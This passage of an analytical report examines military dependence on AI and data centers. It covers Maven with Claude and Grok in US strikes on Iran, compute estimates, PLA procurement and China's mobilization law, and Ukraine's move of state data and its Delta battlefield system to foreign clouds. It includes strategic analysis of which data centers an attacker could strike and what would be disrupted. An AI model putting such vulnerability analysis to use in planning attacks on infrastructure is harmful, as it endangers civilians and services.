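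There is less evidence about Claude's tasks in the campaign itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" (RTÉ), but the details come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that the command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles (Olson, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, 2026). The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets during planning, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance (Oninvest, *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*).

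The Post relied on two unnamed sources, and George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using the model. The Post also described Maven and Claude as one product. The coordinates presumably came from Maven's sensor data, because a language model cannot locate a launcher on its own. An expert quoted by Scientific American said that Claude sits on top of existing software and is not connected to weapons.

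Claude's hosting is also partly inferred. The Soufan Center (2026) judged in *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* that Central Command "likely" accessed Claude through Palantir's platforms. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the military runs Claude on AWS for some intelligence functions. Neither source identifies the data centers.

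A court case then made it less clear which model did what. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over gas turbines that power the company's data centers near Memphis. The government asked the court to dismiss the suit and filed a sworn declaration by Stanley, who credited xAI's Grok model, working inside Maven, with helping American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The Post had credited Claude with a part in the same opening strikes, and CSIS describes Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language models up to the time it wrote. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes wording that Maven "enabled" the strikes. The 2,000 targets are best read as Maven's total, with the shares of Claude, Grok and the older vision models unknown. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's role, because it was defending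 xAI's power supply.

### Frontier models across the department

Most military users of AI have never opened Maven. The Pentagon launched a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025. By May 2026, according to Stanley, it had more than 1.2 million users, who had set up over 60,000 agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that the portal began with Google's Gemini and has since added tools from OpenAI and xAI. Stanley's examples of its use include looking up the US Code and answering questions on the law of armed conflict. Losing the portal would slow much of the department's paperwork, but most of it could wait.

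By May 2026 the Pentagon had also agreed with eight companies to put their AI products on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, a mix of model developers, cloud providers and a chip maker. In June the Justice Department said three models were suitable for critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks, as Kanu reported in *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (2026).

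The Pentagon wanted more suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic left it short of alternatives. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that it had been "single-threaded" on one AI company and that connecting another model to a classified system took a lot of work. Having several models installed protects the forces against a dispute with one supplier or a fault in one model, but a missile strike could still disable all the models if they run on servers in the same building.

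### Would losing a training site stop a fielded model?

A model on a classified network runs on servers inside that network. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, the company cannot see what they do, control them or shut them down (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic had a legal interest in saying so, but the claim fits how isolated networks work. If the claim is right, bombing the developer's training cluster would not shut down the deployed model.

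The NAACP's suit against xAI helps show what the military would lose if a particular training site shut down. The NAACP wants to halt 27 turbines, with 495 megawatts of capacity, that power Colossus 2, where xAI trains Grok. An attacker who wrecked the turbines would cause much the same damage. Stanley, writing in support of keeping them on, had every reason to describe the military harm at its worst. The loss he described, as quoted by Utility Dive, was of future models; xAI "would lose capacity to train and develop future, improved versions of Grok", and the Pentagon's ability to keep pace with adversaries would suffer. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. govt asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* describes Grok as running at Colossus 2, but the passages quoted from the declaration describe training there. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in October (*Judge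 denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

Fielded models become less accurate as conditions change. Soldiers in the Army's exercises noticed that a vision model was getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers had to improve it. Better enemy decoys would cause the same problem. If a force could no longer retrain its models, their accuracy would probably fall over weeks or months. But vision models are much smaller than Grok or Claude, and retraining one takes far less computing. Mazol also said that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centers to train models on classified data. Any retraining on classified imagery must therefore already happen elsewhere, and a raid on a commercial campus would not interrupt it.

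Some links between the commercial and military sides remain. CSIS thinks Palantir's engineers may use commercial models to write and repair Maven's code, but cannot confirm it. The armed forces might also need to borrow commercial chips after a raid. *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, an Axios article, cites experts who say national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they lose in wartime.

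### How much hardware the models need

Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, according to Stanley's declaration, which C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of a word. From this figure it is possible to estimate roughly how many chips the work needs:

chips = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (operations per second per chip)

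Two billion tokens a day is about 23,000 a second. For each token, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). The size of the military's models is secret, but if they use 500 billion parameters per token, each token takes 10^12 operations, and the total is 2.3 × 10^16 a second. If each chip sustains 2 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly a fifth of the peak for a good AI chip of 2023, the average load would need about 115 chips.

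Real systems need more chips, because demand has peaks, writing text is slower than reading it, and there should be a backup. Allowing ten times as many brings the total to 1,150 chips, which would draw about 1.6 megawatts at Colossus 1's rate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Colossus 1 has 220,000 chips, so this work would use about half of one percent of them. The estimate could easily be several times too low, but the work would need about 190 times as many chips to fill the site.

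Officials nevertheless call computing power a bottleneck. Their demand is growing fast, and classified work needs secure hardware. Stanley wants to take Maven and its sister data platform from some 50,000 users to more than three million. If computing grew in proportion, the 1,150 chips would have to increase to 69,000, which would draw almost 100 megawatts. Military inference would then need one or more sites on the scale of a commercial AI campus, which would give an attacker a more obvious target.

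The Pentagon's planned response, AI Arsenal, would have national centers of 100 megawatts or more for training on classified data, regional centers of at least 10 megawatts, and portable units of up to 1 megawatt that can work with no outside connection. Stanley cited Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers when he presented the plan in May, and Congress was still considering the funding in September. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, one of the largest portable units could hold about 700 chips, which is more than the average top-secret load needs by the estimate above, and vision models can run on far fewer.

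A portable unit doesn't replace Maven, though. When its link is down, it can still search video from nearby drones and answer questions about documents already loaded, but it cannot receive new satellite images or updates on where other headquarters have sent their aircraft. Published evidence suggests that few units are in the field. In May, Stanley mentioned one delivery and four more on the way.

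### Working without Maven

Before Maven, staff collected the data, studied it, sought permission and matched weapons to targets largely by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The work was slow, but in early tests people identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Today's models are presumably better, but a staff that went back to manual work would still lose more speed than accuracy.

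Returning to earlier methods gets harder as the old tools and habits disappear. At the conference Defense One covered, Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. If the services have switched those systems off, staff who lost Maven would have to revive them or work with maps, chat messages and spreadsheets. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, Terrill reports, and the Army is building Maven into its schools (Stenson's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, 2026). In a few years, many officers will never have run a targeting cell without it.

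The exercises that Probasco studied measured how well a cell performs with Maven. They do not show how the same 20 people would manage if Maven failed. A better test would cut off a trained staff's access to Maven without warning, halfway through an exercise, and count the targets they handle over the next day and the next week. Testers would also have to find out where the extra people would come from, since a cell cut from 2,000 people to 20 cannot return to the old method without them.

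### Necessary, or only faster?

The American military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and 13,000 in 38 days. Staff who could handle only 100 targets a day would have needed 130 days for the same list. Joe O'Callaghan, an official who helped develop Maven for the Army, says every commander now uses the AI, including those who deny it. The Decoder, citing the Post, reports that the forces also kept using Claude after the president ordered agencies to stop, because it had become too important to remove.

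But 100 a day is a doubtful baseline. Cooper called the opening of the Iran campaign nearly double the scale of the American assault on Iraq in 2003. If so, the military managed about half the pace in 2003 without Maven. It had far more staff then and months to draw up its target lists, but in any war planners can list fixed targets such as bunkers and airfields in peacetime. Planners had suggestions from Maven and Claude before the bombing of Iran began, and any lists saved elsewhere would have survived the loss of the software on the second day.

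The language models look like the easiest part of Maven to do without. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain, which takes 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then to 5,000. The campaign struck an average of 342 a day. On those figures, a force that lost Claude and Grok but kept the rest of Maven could still have processed 1,000 targets a day, nearly three times the campaign's average and just enough for the first day. The official's multipliers are rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something else limited the campaign, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions. Stanley said the war showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan against its stocks of munitions.

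The data platform and the vision models are much harder to replace when the target moves. A 12-hour manual process works for a bunker but is too slow for a missile launcher that drives away an hour after firing. If an attacker destroyed Maven's servers and their backups, American forces could still use saved target lists to retaliate against fixed sites. They would find it much harder to hunt mobile launchers until engineers restored the system or enough analysts returned to do the work manually.

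## China's armed forces and Chinese cloud companies

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI models, chips and software from civilian companies, but it is much less clear that it runs operations in those companies' data centers. The best public evidence comes from PLA purchasing notices, which suggest that most units want AI hardware in their own buildings.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of connecting its civilian and defense economies so that the PLA can draw on civilian technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defense plans. The policy aims partly to open military purchasing to more bidders. Officials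 now use the phrase less often in public, but their goals have not changed. The policy encourages companies to sell to the PLA, but it is not evidence that any particular company does.

### Mobilization law

China's mobilization law lets the state requisition computing resources it has not bought. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission, in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, that the original 2010 law allowed the authorities to requisition public and private resources in a crisis. China's legislature adopted a revised law in August 2026, which took effect on October 1, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

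According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026), two of the changes matter for private companies. The state can now invoke the law when its sovereignty, security or development interests are under "direct threat", which probably includes situations short of war. It can also "expropriate" private property, a word that implies more lasting control than the old "requisition". The institute expects the state could use the law to mobilize the civilian AI sector.

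The draft that legislators published in April dealt with computing in more detail. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* found that it added data and software to the goods that companies must stockpile and supply to the military first, and that it promoted technical standards common to civilian and military systems. Article 9 of the Chinese text (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, 2026) obliges organizations to prepare for mobilization in peacetime. According to Datenna (2026), a company that sells intelligence on China, the final law kept the draft's plan for a data service to support mobilization. Legislators may have changed other articles.

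If the PLA lost its own servers, these powers would let it take over surviving machines in commercial data centers. A strike on a commercial campus would destroy part of that reserve even if no military work was running there at the time. Once the PLA had legal control of a building, engineers would still have to remove the previous users' work, install military software and encryption, copy in the data, and connect the site to military networks. Without preparation, that would probably take days or weeks. Common standards and peacetime duties could shorten the delay, but it is not public whether any Chinese cloud company has rehearsed such a handover.

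### What the PLA buys

The PLA publishes many of its requests for proposals and contract awards online. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used keyword searches and language models to find the AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They checked a sample by hand, and their final set had 2,857 notices listing 1,560 winners.

Of the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. State-owned companies won fewer contracts, but theirs averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the companies that reported no state ownership. Most of the top contract winners were still arms conglomerates and defense universities. iFlytek Digital was the only company without declared state ownership to win 20 contracts, and its work included speech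 translation and a decision-support system.

Only 2,090 of the notices included a price. Those prices total $535.5 million and average about $256,000, roughly the price of one server with eight high-end AI chips and too little to buy a cloud region. The collection contains no classified contracts, so larger or more sensitive deals may well exist.

Counts like these depend heavily on the search method. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (Datenna, 2025) identified 1,617 AI tenders among more than 850,000 PLA records going back to 2020. The total number of PLA notices is also uncertain. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, and at that rate Datenna's entire collection would equal about 34 days of notices. None of the studies can therefore show what share of its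 computing the PLA buys from commercial suppliers.

Requests for proposals are more useful than award notices for learning where a system will run, since an award notice names the supplier but may not show this. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years. Most of those they reviewed sought chips to install on the PLA's premises, while "several" asked for access to cloud computing.

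One of the cloud requests, from July 2024, shows the possible scale. A PLA unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the request comes to

10,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 1,140 cores running for a year.

The unit wanted to rent outside computing, but only a small amount that eighteen servers with 64 cores each could supply. Supercomputers also mostly run simulations and research that can be delayed.

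This is fairly good evidence that ordinary PLA units prefer their own machines. It is weaker evidence about the most important systems, because a headquarters that wanted to run command software in a commercial cloud would be unlikely to say so publicly.

### Commercial models on military machines

PLA units also ask for commercial language models by name. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen tenders from that year that indicated use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools within six months. One unit wanted a system for translating, drafting documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Another wanted DeepSeek in a system for commanding a group of unmanned vehicles.

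These requests show what units want, which may differ from what they have in service. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses such documents as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA "very likely" uses models from DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, among others, for intelligence work.

DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computers without an account with the developer. The developer may never know they are using it. A PLA unit can copy the model to an isolated network and use it for as long as the unit's hardware works. The American military, by contrast, needs a supplier's agreement to install a closed model such as Claude.

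The hardware can be modest. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. The minimum number of chips needed to hold a model is

chips ≥ (parameters × bytes per parameter) / memory per chip.

At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The Qwen model takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one. DeepSeek's full-size R1 model has 671 billion parameters and, at one byte each, would need at least nine chips, plus some room for working memory. Sixteen chips would draw about 22 kilowatts at Colossus 1's rate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A military server room can supply that much power, though serving thousands of users at once would take many more chips.

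Bombing DeepSeek's data centers, like bombing an American developer's, would mainly delay its next model. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading commercial labs would also slow the PLA, because those labs, not the government, develop the country's most capable models. This is a reasonable argument about the PLA's strength in later years, but it gives an attacker little reason to expect an effect on a war already under way. Even the later loss may be smaller than it looks, because the PLA could replace a missing Chinese model with a foreign one that anyone can download. Recorded Future judges that the PLA very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI as well.

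Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers also want models that run at the tactical edge in case of jamming. Some claim that DeepSeek is small enough to run on a drone, which can only be true of cut-down versions. The full R1 needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and experts at a PLA artillery academy have ruled it out for small autonomous platforms. Other Chinese evaluators complain of fluctuating delays and overly aggressive target assignments. They also worry that a rival can study an openly released model for weaknesses. The PLA is still debating these problems, so it has probably not made the models essential to its operations.

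### Huawei, China Telecom and the "smart military" data center

Huawei's best-documented role is making chips. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, builds its machines mainly on Huawei processors. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA had turned more to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this, according to BusinessWorld. A unit that owns Huawei chips depends on Huawei for replacements, but it can keep using the chips if Huawei's cloud fails.

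The broadest study of the data centers themselves is *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence, and SCSP, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. They identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, 106 of them operating. They also found that 59 of the 856 owners, operators, technology suppliers and parent organizations they traced, or 7 percent, had ties to the PLA.

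The definition of a tie is loose. It includes being a registered PLA supplier, even if what the company sells the PLA is unrelated to the data center. It also includes appearing on the US government's list of Chinese military companies, so part of the count repeats American allegations and cannot independently support them. The named examples are mostly research links. China Telecom published work on deep reinforcement learning with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in 2025. Huawei supports centers for its AI chips at universities that Strider and SCSP class as PLA-affiliated. For Tencent, they cite AI research offices abroad.

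The study's strongest example of a shared data center is the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, a $1.5 billion site that two state-owned companies set up with Huawei in 2022. It is a general-purpose AI center, but it advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, military databases and analysis of images for combat. The advertising shows that the center is seeking PLA customers but not that the PLA runs anything there, so the study's summary overstates the evidence when it describes large new AI data centers as "servicing military applications".

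### The allegations about Alibaba

Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that the company gave technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets. The memo also alleged that Alibaba passed customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records to the Chinese authorities and the PLA, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*. Alibaba called the report "completely false", and the Financial Times could not verify the claims. The memo drew on declassified top-secret intelligence, but the report did not specify the capabilities or operations involved, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*.

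The second claim came in June 2026, when the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which had grown from roughly 130 entries to 188. The stated reason, according to OPB's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026), was that Alibaba supports the defense industry through its affiliation with China's industry ministry. This claim concerns the company's connections and would hold even if Alibaba hosted no PLA work.

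Later that month, Alibaba sued the Pentagon in a federal court in California, arguing that the designation had "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process (Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). A spokesperson told Global Times that Alibaba was not a Chinese military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026).

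If the memo is right about customer records, Alibaba's commercial databases are a source of intelligence for the PLA. Destroying them would cut off new records, but the PLA would keep whatever it had already copied. Neither claim shows that a PLA command, logistics or targeting system runs in Alibaba's cloud.

### The inland hubs

China is concentrating its new data centers in eight hub areas under a policy called "East Data, West Compute". Four surround large urban regions and handle work that needs quick responses. The other four, in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have plentiful clean energy and take work that can wait. Guidance from 2023 called for the hubs to hold 60 percent of new computing capacity and encouraged companies to move AI training and inference west.

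Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had more than 125,000 petaflops of computing capacity by June 2026, 96 percent of it for AI, according to Lian (2026). (A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second.) A year earlier, Strider and SCSP had found about 350,000 petaflops in the operating AI centers for which they had figures. The two totals may count different kinds of calculation, but they suggest that an attacker could reach a large share of China's commercial AI capacity in one city.

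The stated reasons for the policy are to use western energy and relieve the crowded east. The argument for a military role relies on doctrine and on what the centers could be used for. Hoffman cites a March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, which states that civilian infrastructure can directly become part of the combat system. Strider and SCSP suggest that Chinese computing centers abroad could serve PLA forces operating there. Neither source identifies a PLA workload in an inland hub. If the PLA did use the western hubs, the likeliest jobs would be training models and searching stored imagery, because those can tolerate network delay.

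### What an outside attacker could find out

China has published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's cloud contract, so researchers have to piece the PLA's arrangements together from thousands of small purchases.

| What an outsider can learn | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main military cloud providers | Four named companies | Not public |
| Rules on number and spacing of sites | Published | Not public |
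| Where classified work runs | Company-built regions, addresses secret | Probably military premises for most AI work |
| Locations of commercial AI sites | Many known | Many known |
| Military work at a given commercial site | Not public | Not public |

The secret material behind the Alibaba memo suggests that intelligence agencies know more than the public studies show. But even a well-informed agency would struggle to prove that a commercial campus held no military work. The public studies cite no PLA contract to host a working command system and no commercial outage that stopped a unit's operations, either of which would be better evidence of dependence.

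On present evidence, a strike on a Chinese commercial AI campus would probably interrupt little of the PLA's current work. This could change within weeks in a crisis, because the mobilization law lets the state move military work into a building that held none when the attacker last checked. The PLA's own server rooms would be a more direct target, but many are presumably on military bases, and bombing a base is plainly an attack on China's armed forces.

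## Ukraine's move of state data abroad in 2022

A week before Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, the Ukrainian government ran entirely on servers in government buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Most PLA units also seem to prefer keeping their data on their own servers. Within months, Ukraine had copied much of its data to commercial data centers in other countries. Most of the published details about the move come from the companies that did the work and had an interest in praising it.

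### A new law, a week before the invasion

Ukrainian law had required public bodies and some private companies to keep certain data on servers inside the country. A bill on cloud services had been in parliament since December 2019, and one version would have banned storage abroad. The European Business Association, which represents companies in Ukraine, objected, and the final text left the ban out. The bill passed with 232 votes on February 17, 2022. If the ban had remained, ministries could have legally moved their data only to other buildings within range of Russian missiles. The law forbids providers to put equipment in occupied territory or in an aggressor state, according to Chambers' *The National Bank of Ukraine to regulate the use of cloud technologies*.

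Ukraine's digital ministry announced on March 16 that state authorities could now store data with cloud services, the Kyiv Independent reported. Two days later, parliament announced a second law, which let state bodies use servers abroad for their information systems and public registers (Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022)). By then Amazon's storage devices had been in Ukraine for almost three weeks, so officials had probably begun copying data before all the rules were in place.

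### Three storage devices through Poland

On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, who runs AWS's work with governments, had lunch with the Ukrainian ambassador in London. On paper, they listed the records the state most needed to save, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*. The list included the population register, land and property ownership, tax payments, bank records, education records and anti-corruption databases. Property records mattered partly because an occupier can hand out homes more easily when nobody can prove who owned them.

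AWS then sent three Snowballs, rugged, suitcase-sized devices for carrying data into and out of its cloud. They flew from Dublin to Kraków, Poland, and arrived on Saturday morning, two days after the lunch. Ukrainians took them across the border, and they reached their destinations that night and early on Sunday, according to Amazon (2022).

Each device holds up to 80 terabytes (Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022)), so the three could hold 240. Sending that much over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take 22 days. The most valuable records may have needed far less room. A register with ten kilobytes of text on each of 40 million people takes up 400 gigabytes, so one Snowball could hold 200 such registers. Scanned documents would take up much more space.

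Maxwell declined to tell The Stack, a technology news site, whether the devices had physically left Ukraine again, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Amazon got loaded devices back and that much of the data traveled over secure networks. Networks probably carried most of it, given the volume. Amazon reported over 10 petabytes by June 9, 2022, which would fill 125 Snowballs, so the first three would have had to make about 42 trips each. Ten petabytes over the 105 days since the invasion averages nearly 9 gigabits per second. Moving that much data was possible only because Ukraine's links to the rest of Europe kept working.

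### How much moved, and when

Over ten weeks, Microsoft, the digital ministry and more than 90 officials across the government moved many of the central government's most important operations to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft promised $107 million of free technology services. Ukraine kept some data in a private cloud in Poland, Data Center Dynamics reported. Google and Cloudflare also moved or protected Ukrainian systems, according to Lawfare, a national security publication.

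Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud* gives Amazon's early figures for the move, and GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country* gives a count from George Dubinskiy, then a deputy digital minister. The latest count is in dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*.

| Date | Who counted | What had moved |
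| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Amazon | 27 ministries, 18 universities, 61 government migrations, over 10 petabytes |
| June 2022 | Microsoft | 20 ministries, over 100 state agencies and state-owned enterprises |
| June 2022 | Dubinskiy | About 150 registers or backups, moved or under discussion |
| April 2023 | Amazon | 42 government authorities, 24 universities, 100 government migrations, over 10 petabytes |
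| February 2025 | Digital ministry | Over 100 registers and other systems |

The rows overlap, because one ministry could use both companies. They also use different definitions of a ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that 16 of 17 ministries moved "within days" (TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'*), while Microsoft's report counted 20 and Amazon first counted 27. Amazon later changed its wording to "government authorities", so its first count probably included other agencies. Amazon's figure for data volume stayed the same while its number of migrations rose by almost two thirds, so the volume figure is presumably out of date.

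Some of the data was also private. PrivatBank, which serves 40 percent of the population, moved 4 petabytes of data and 270 applications from 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. If Amazon's total includes the bank, as the newspaper's list of participants suggests, the bank supplied up to 40 percent of the data.

None of the counts separates stored copies from working services. Dubinskiy said the government moved important databases off old storage systems and then made copies for clouds outside Ukraine (ComplexDiscovery's *From Continuity to Culture?*). A copy of the land register in a foreign data center preserves the record of who owns each field, but a notary can use it to look up an owner only if the register's software is running there too. PrivatBank ran its operations from abroad, but for many state registers it is not public whether anyone had a working service ready before an attack.

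### What the copies saved

A Russian cruise missile hit a government data center early in the war. Dubinskiy said its data was already in a cloud abroad. Neither he nor Microsoft named the building or said which records it had held, so the loss Ukraine avoided is hard to measure.

Cyberattacks had begun the day before the invasion. Microsoft detected Foxblade, a wiper (malware that erases a computer's data), aimed at 19 government and infrastructure organizations. By June it had seen attackers try eight destructive programs against 48 Ukrainian agencies and enterprises. A distant copy helps against a wiper only if it includes older versions of the data that the intruder can't reach, because a standby database that repeats every change will also repeat a malicious deletion.

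Russian forces also seized data centers and network equipment in Kherson, according to *Ukraine’s Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a brief from NATO's cyber defense research center in Tallinn (CCDCOE). A copy abroad lets Ukraine keep using its records, but it doesn't stop Russia from reading the captured ones. Preventing that requires encrypting the disks or having staff wipe them before they leave.

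The electricity grid is the clearest example of a service that kept running, beyond just having its data saved. Microsoft's *Old assumptions won’t protect us* describes a state-owned grid operator that lost its data center to bombing after it had moved to Microsoft's cloud. Its staff drove around the country with satellite dishes on their cars and kept supply and demand in balance. This account comes from the company that sold the cloud service.

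Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister, said at an Amazon conference that the company's decision had saved the Ukrainian government and economy. Microsoft makes a narrower claim, that the move was one reason Russian missiles and malware had limited effect, along with better cyber defense. Microsoft's claim fits the evidence better. Nobody has published an estimate of what would have happened without the copies, and Ukraine's army had also kept the Russians out of Kyiv, where the ministries are.

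The records on the London list were civilian. Losing them would have made it harder for Ukraine to collect taxes, pay pensions and prove ownership. That would have weakened the war effort over months, but gun crews could have kept firing. Microsoft writes that the move to the cloud sustained "civil and military operations", but its examples are ministries, agencies and state companies. The army's main battlefield software was not formally allowed to move abroad until almost a year later.

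### Delta, the army's shared map

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, gathers reports about both sides and shows them to commanders and troops. Volunteers began building it in 2016, and the defense ministry took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*.

When a drone crew sees a tank, someone marks it on Delta's digital map with its type, a picture and the source of the report, so another unit can contact whoever saw it. A commander can filter the map to show only trenches, drones or jamming stations. In late 2024, troops were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Drone crews used a shared timetable called Mission Control to plan about 106,000 missions a month, which helps them avoid jamming each other or flying the same mission. Delta also carries live drone video, and an AI program called Avengers picked out about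 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week from video feeds.

The army relies on Delta much more than it did in 2022. In August 2025 the defense minister announced that it would become the only channel for data exchange across the armed forces, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*. By that December it had more than 200,000 users. A drone intelligence operator told CEPA's *The Heart of War* that fighting without such systems is now practically impossible. But the same article describes how drone crews managed with shop-bought drones and shared video streams in the first months of the war, when Ukraine held its capital. A sudden loss of Delta would probably make the army slower and less coordinated, and, as with Maven, going back to older methods will get harder each year.

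### Where Delta runs

*European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025), a RUSI study that AWS supported, reports that Ukraine first put Delta on "localised" public cloud servers just after the invasion. "Localised" apparently means inside the country. On February 4, 2023, the cabinet allowed Delta to run in a cloud outside Ukraine, which the defense ministry said would protect it from missiles and cyberattacks (Interfax-Ukraine, *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces*).

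The permission alone does not show that Delta's data moved abroad, and the two main studies differ on where it is held. CSIS states that Delta stores and processes all its data on servers abroad. Jarnecki, writing about a year later, found public reports inconclusive but thought foreign hosting likely. He also describes Delta as using both distant public cloud and private cloud closer to the fighting. Both accounts could be correct if the main copy is abroad and smaller servers in Ukraine support units near the front. Neither study names the host country.

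A later law let the defense ministry host a broader range of its systems on clouds in NATO countries. It left out the register of conscripts, which a deputy defense minister said would stay in Ukraine (The Odessa Journal's *Ukraine will be able to host its IT systems in the "clouds"*). The register therefore remains within range of attack, while the map that helps aim drones may be in another country.

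Soldiers can use part of Delta without a connection. The head of a Ukrainian technology charity told CEPA that it can work offline, as can Kropyva, a separate system popular with artillery units. Jarnecki lists a mobile module with offline tools. Neither explains which functions work offline. Presumably a crew can still read the last map it downloaded and note new sightings to send later. It can't receive other units' reports, watch their video or see changes to the flight timetable. An old map is still useful for attacking a trench, but much less useful for attacking a moving tank.

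Ukraine's long-range retaliation should be least affected by a cut connection. Ukraine has struck a refinery about 900 miles away and an air base about 1,200 miles away, and planners can save the data they need for fixed targets like these in advance.

### Can a missile destroy the cloud?

Fedorov and Maxwell both said in late 2022 that missiles could not destroy the cloud. That is nearly true of data with copies in several distant regions, since an attacker would have to hit every copy, but it is false for a particular group of data centers, such as Amazon's sites in the Gulf, which Iranian drones damaged.

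A user also needs more than surviving data. A tax office in Kharkiv needs electricity, a working local network, a link out of Ukraine and a login service that recognizes its staff. Leaving out the login and treating the other failures as independent,

P(service works) = P(data and servers survive) × P(local power) × P(link abroad).

If the data abroad is available 99.9 percent of the time, power 90 percent and the network link 80 percent, the office can work about 72 percent of the time. Another copy in Ireland would improve only the first figure, which is already close to 100 percent. In practice the failures are not independent, because a blackout can also stop the local network. Fedorov said at the time that blackouts from Russian air strikes were Ukraine's biggest challenge, The Stack reported.

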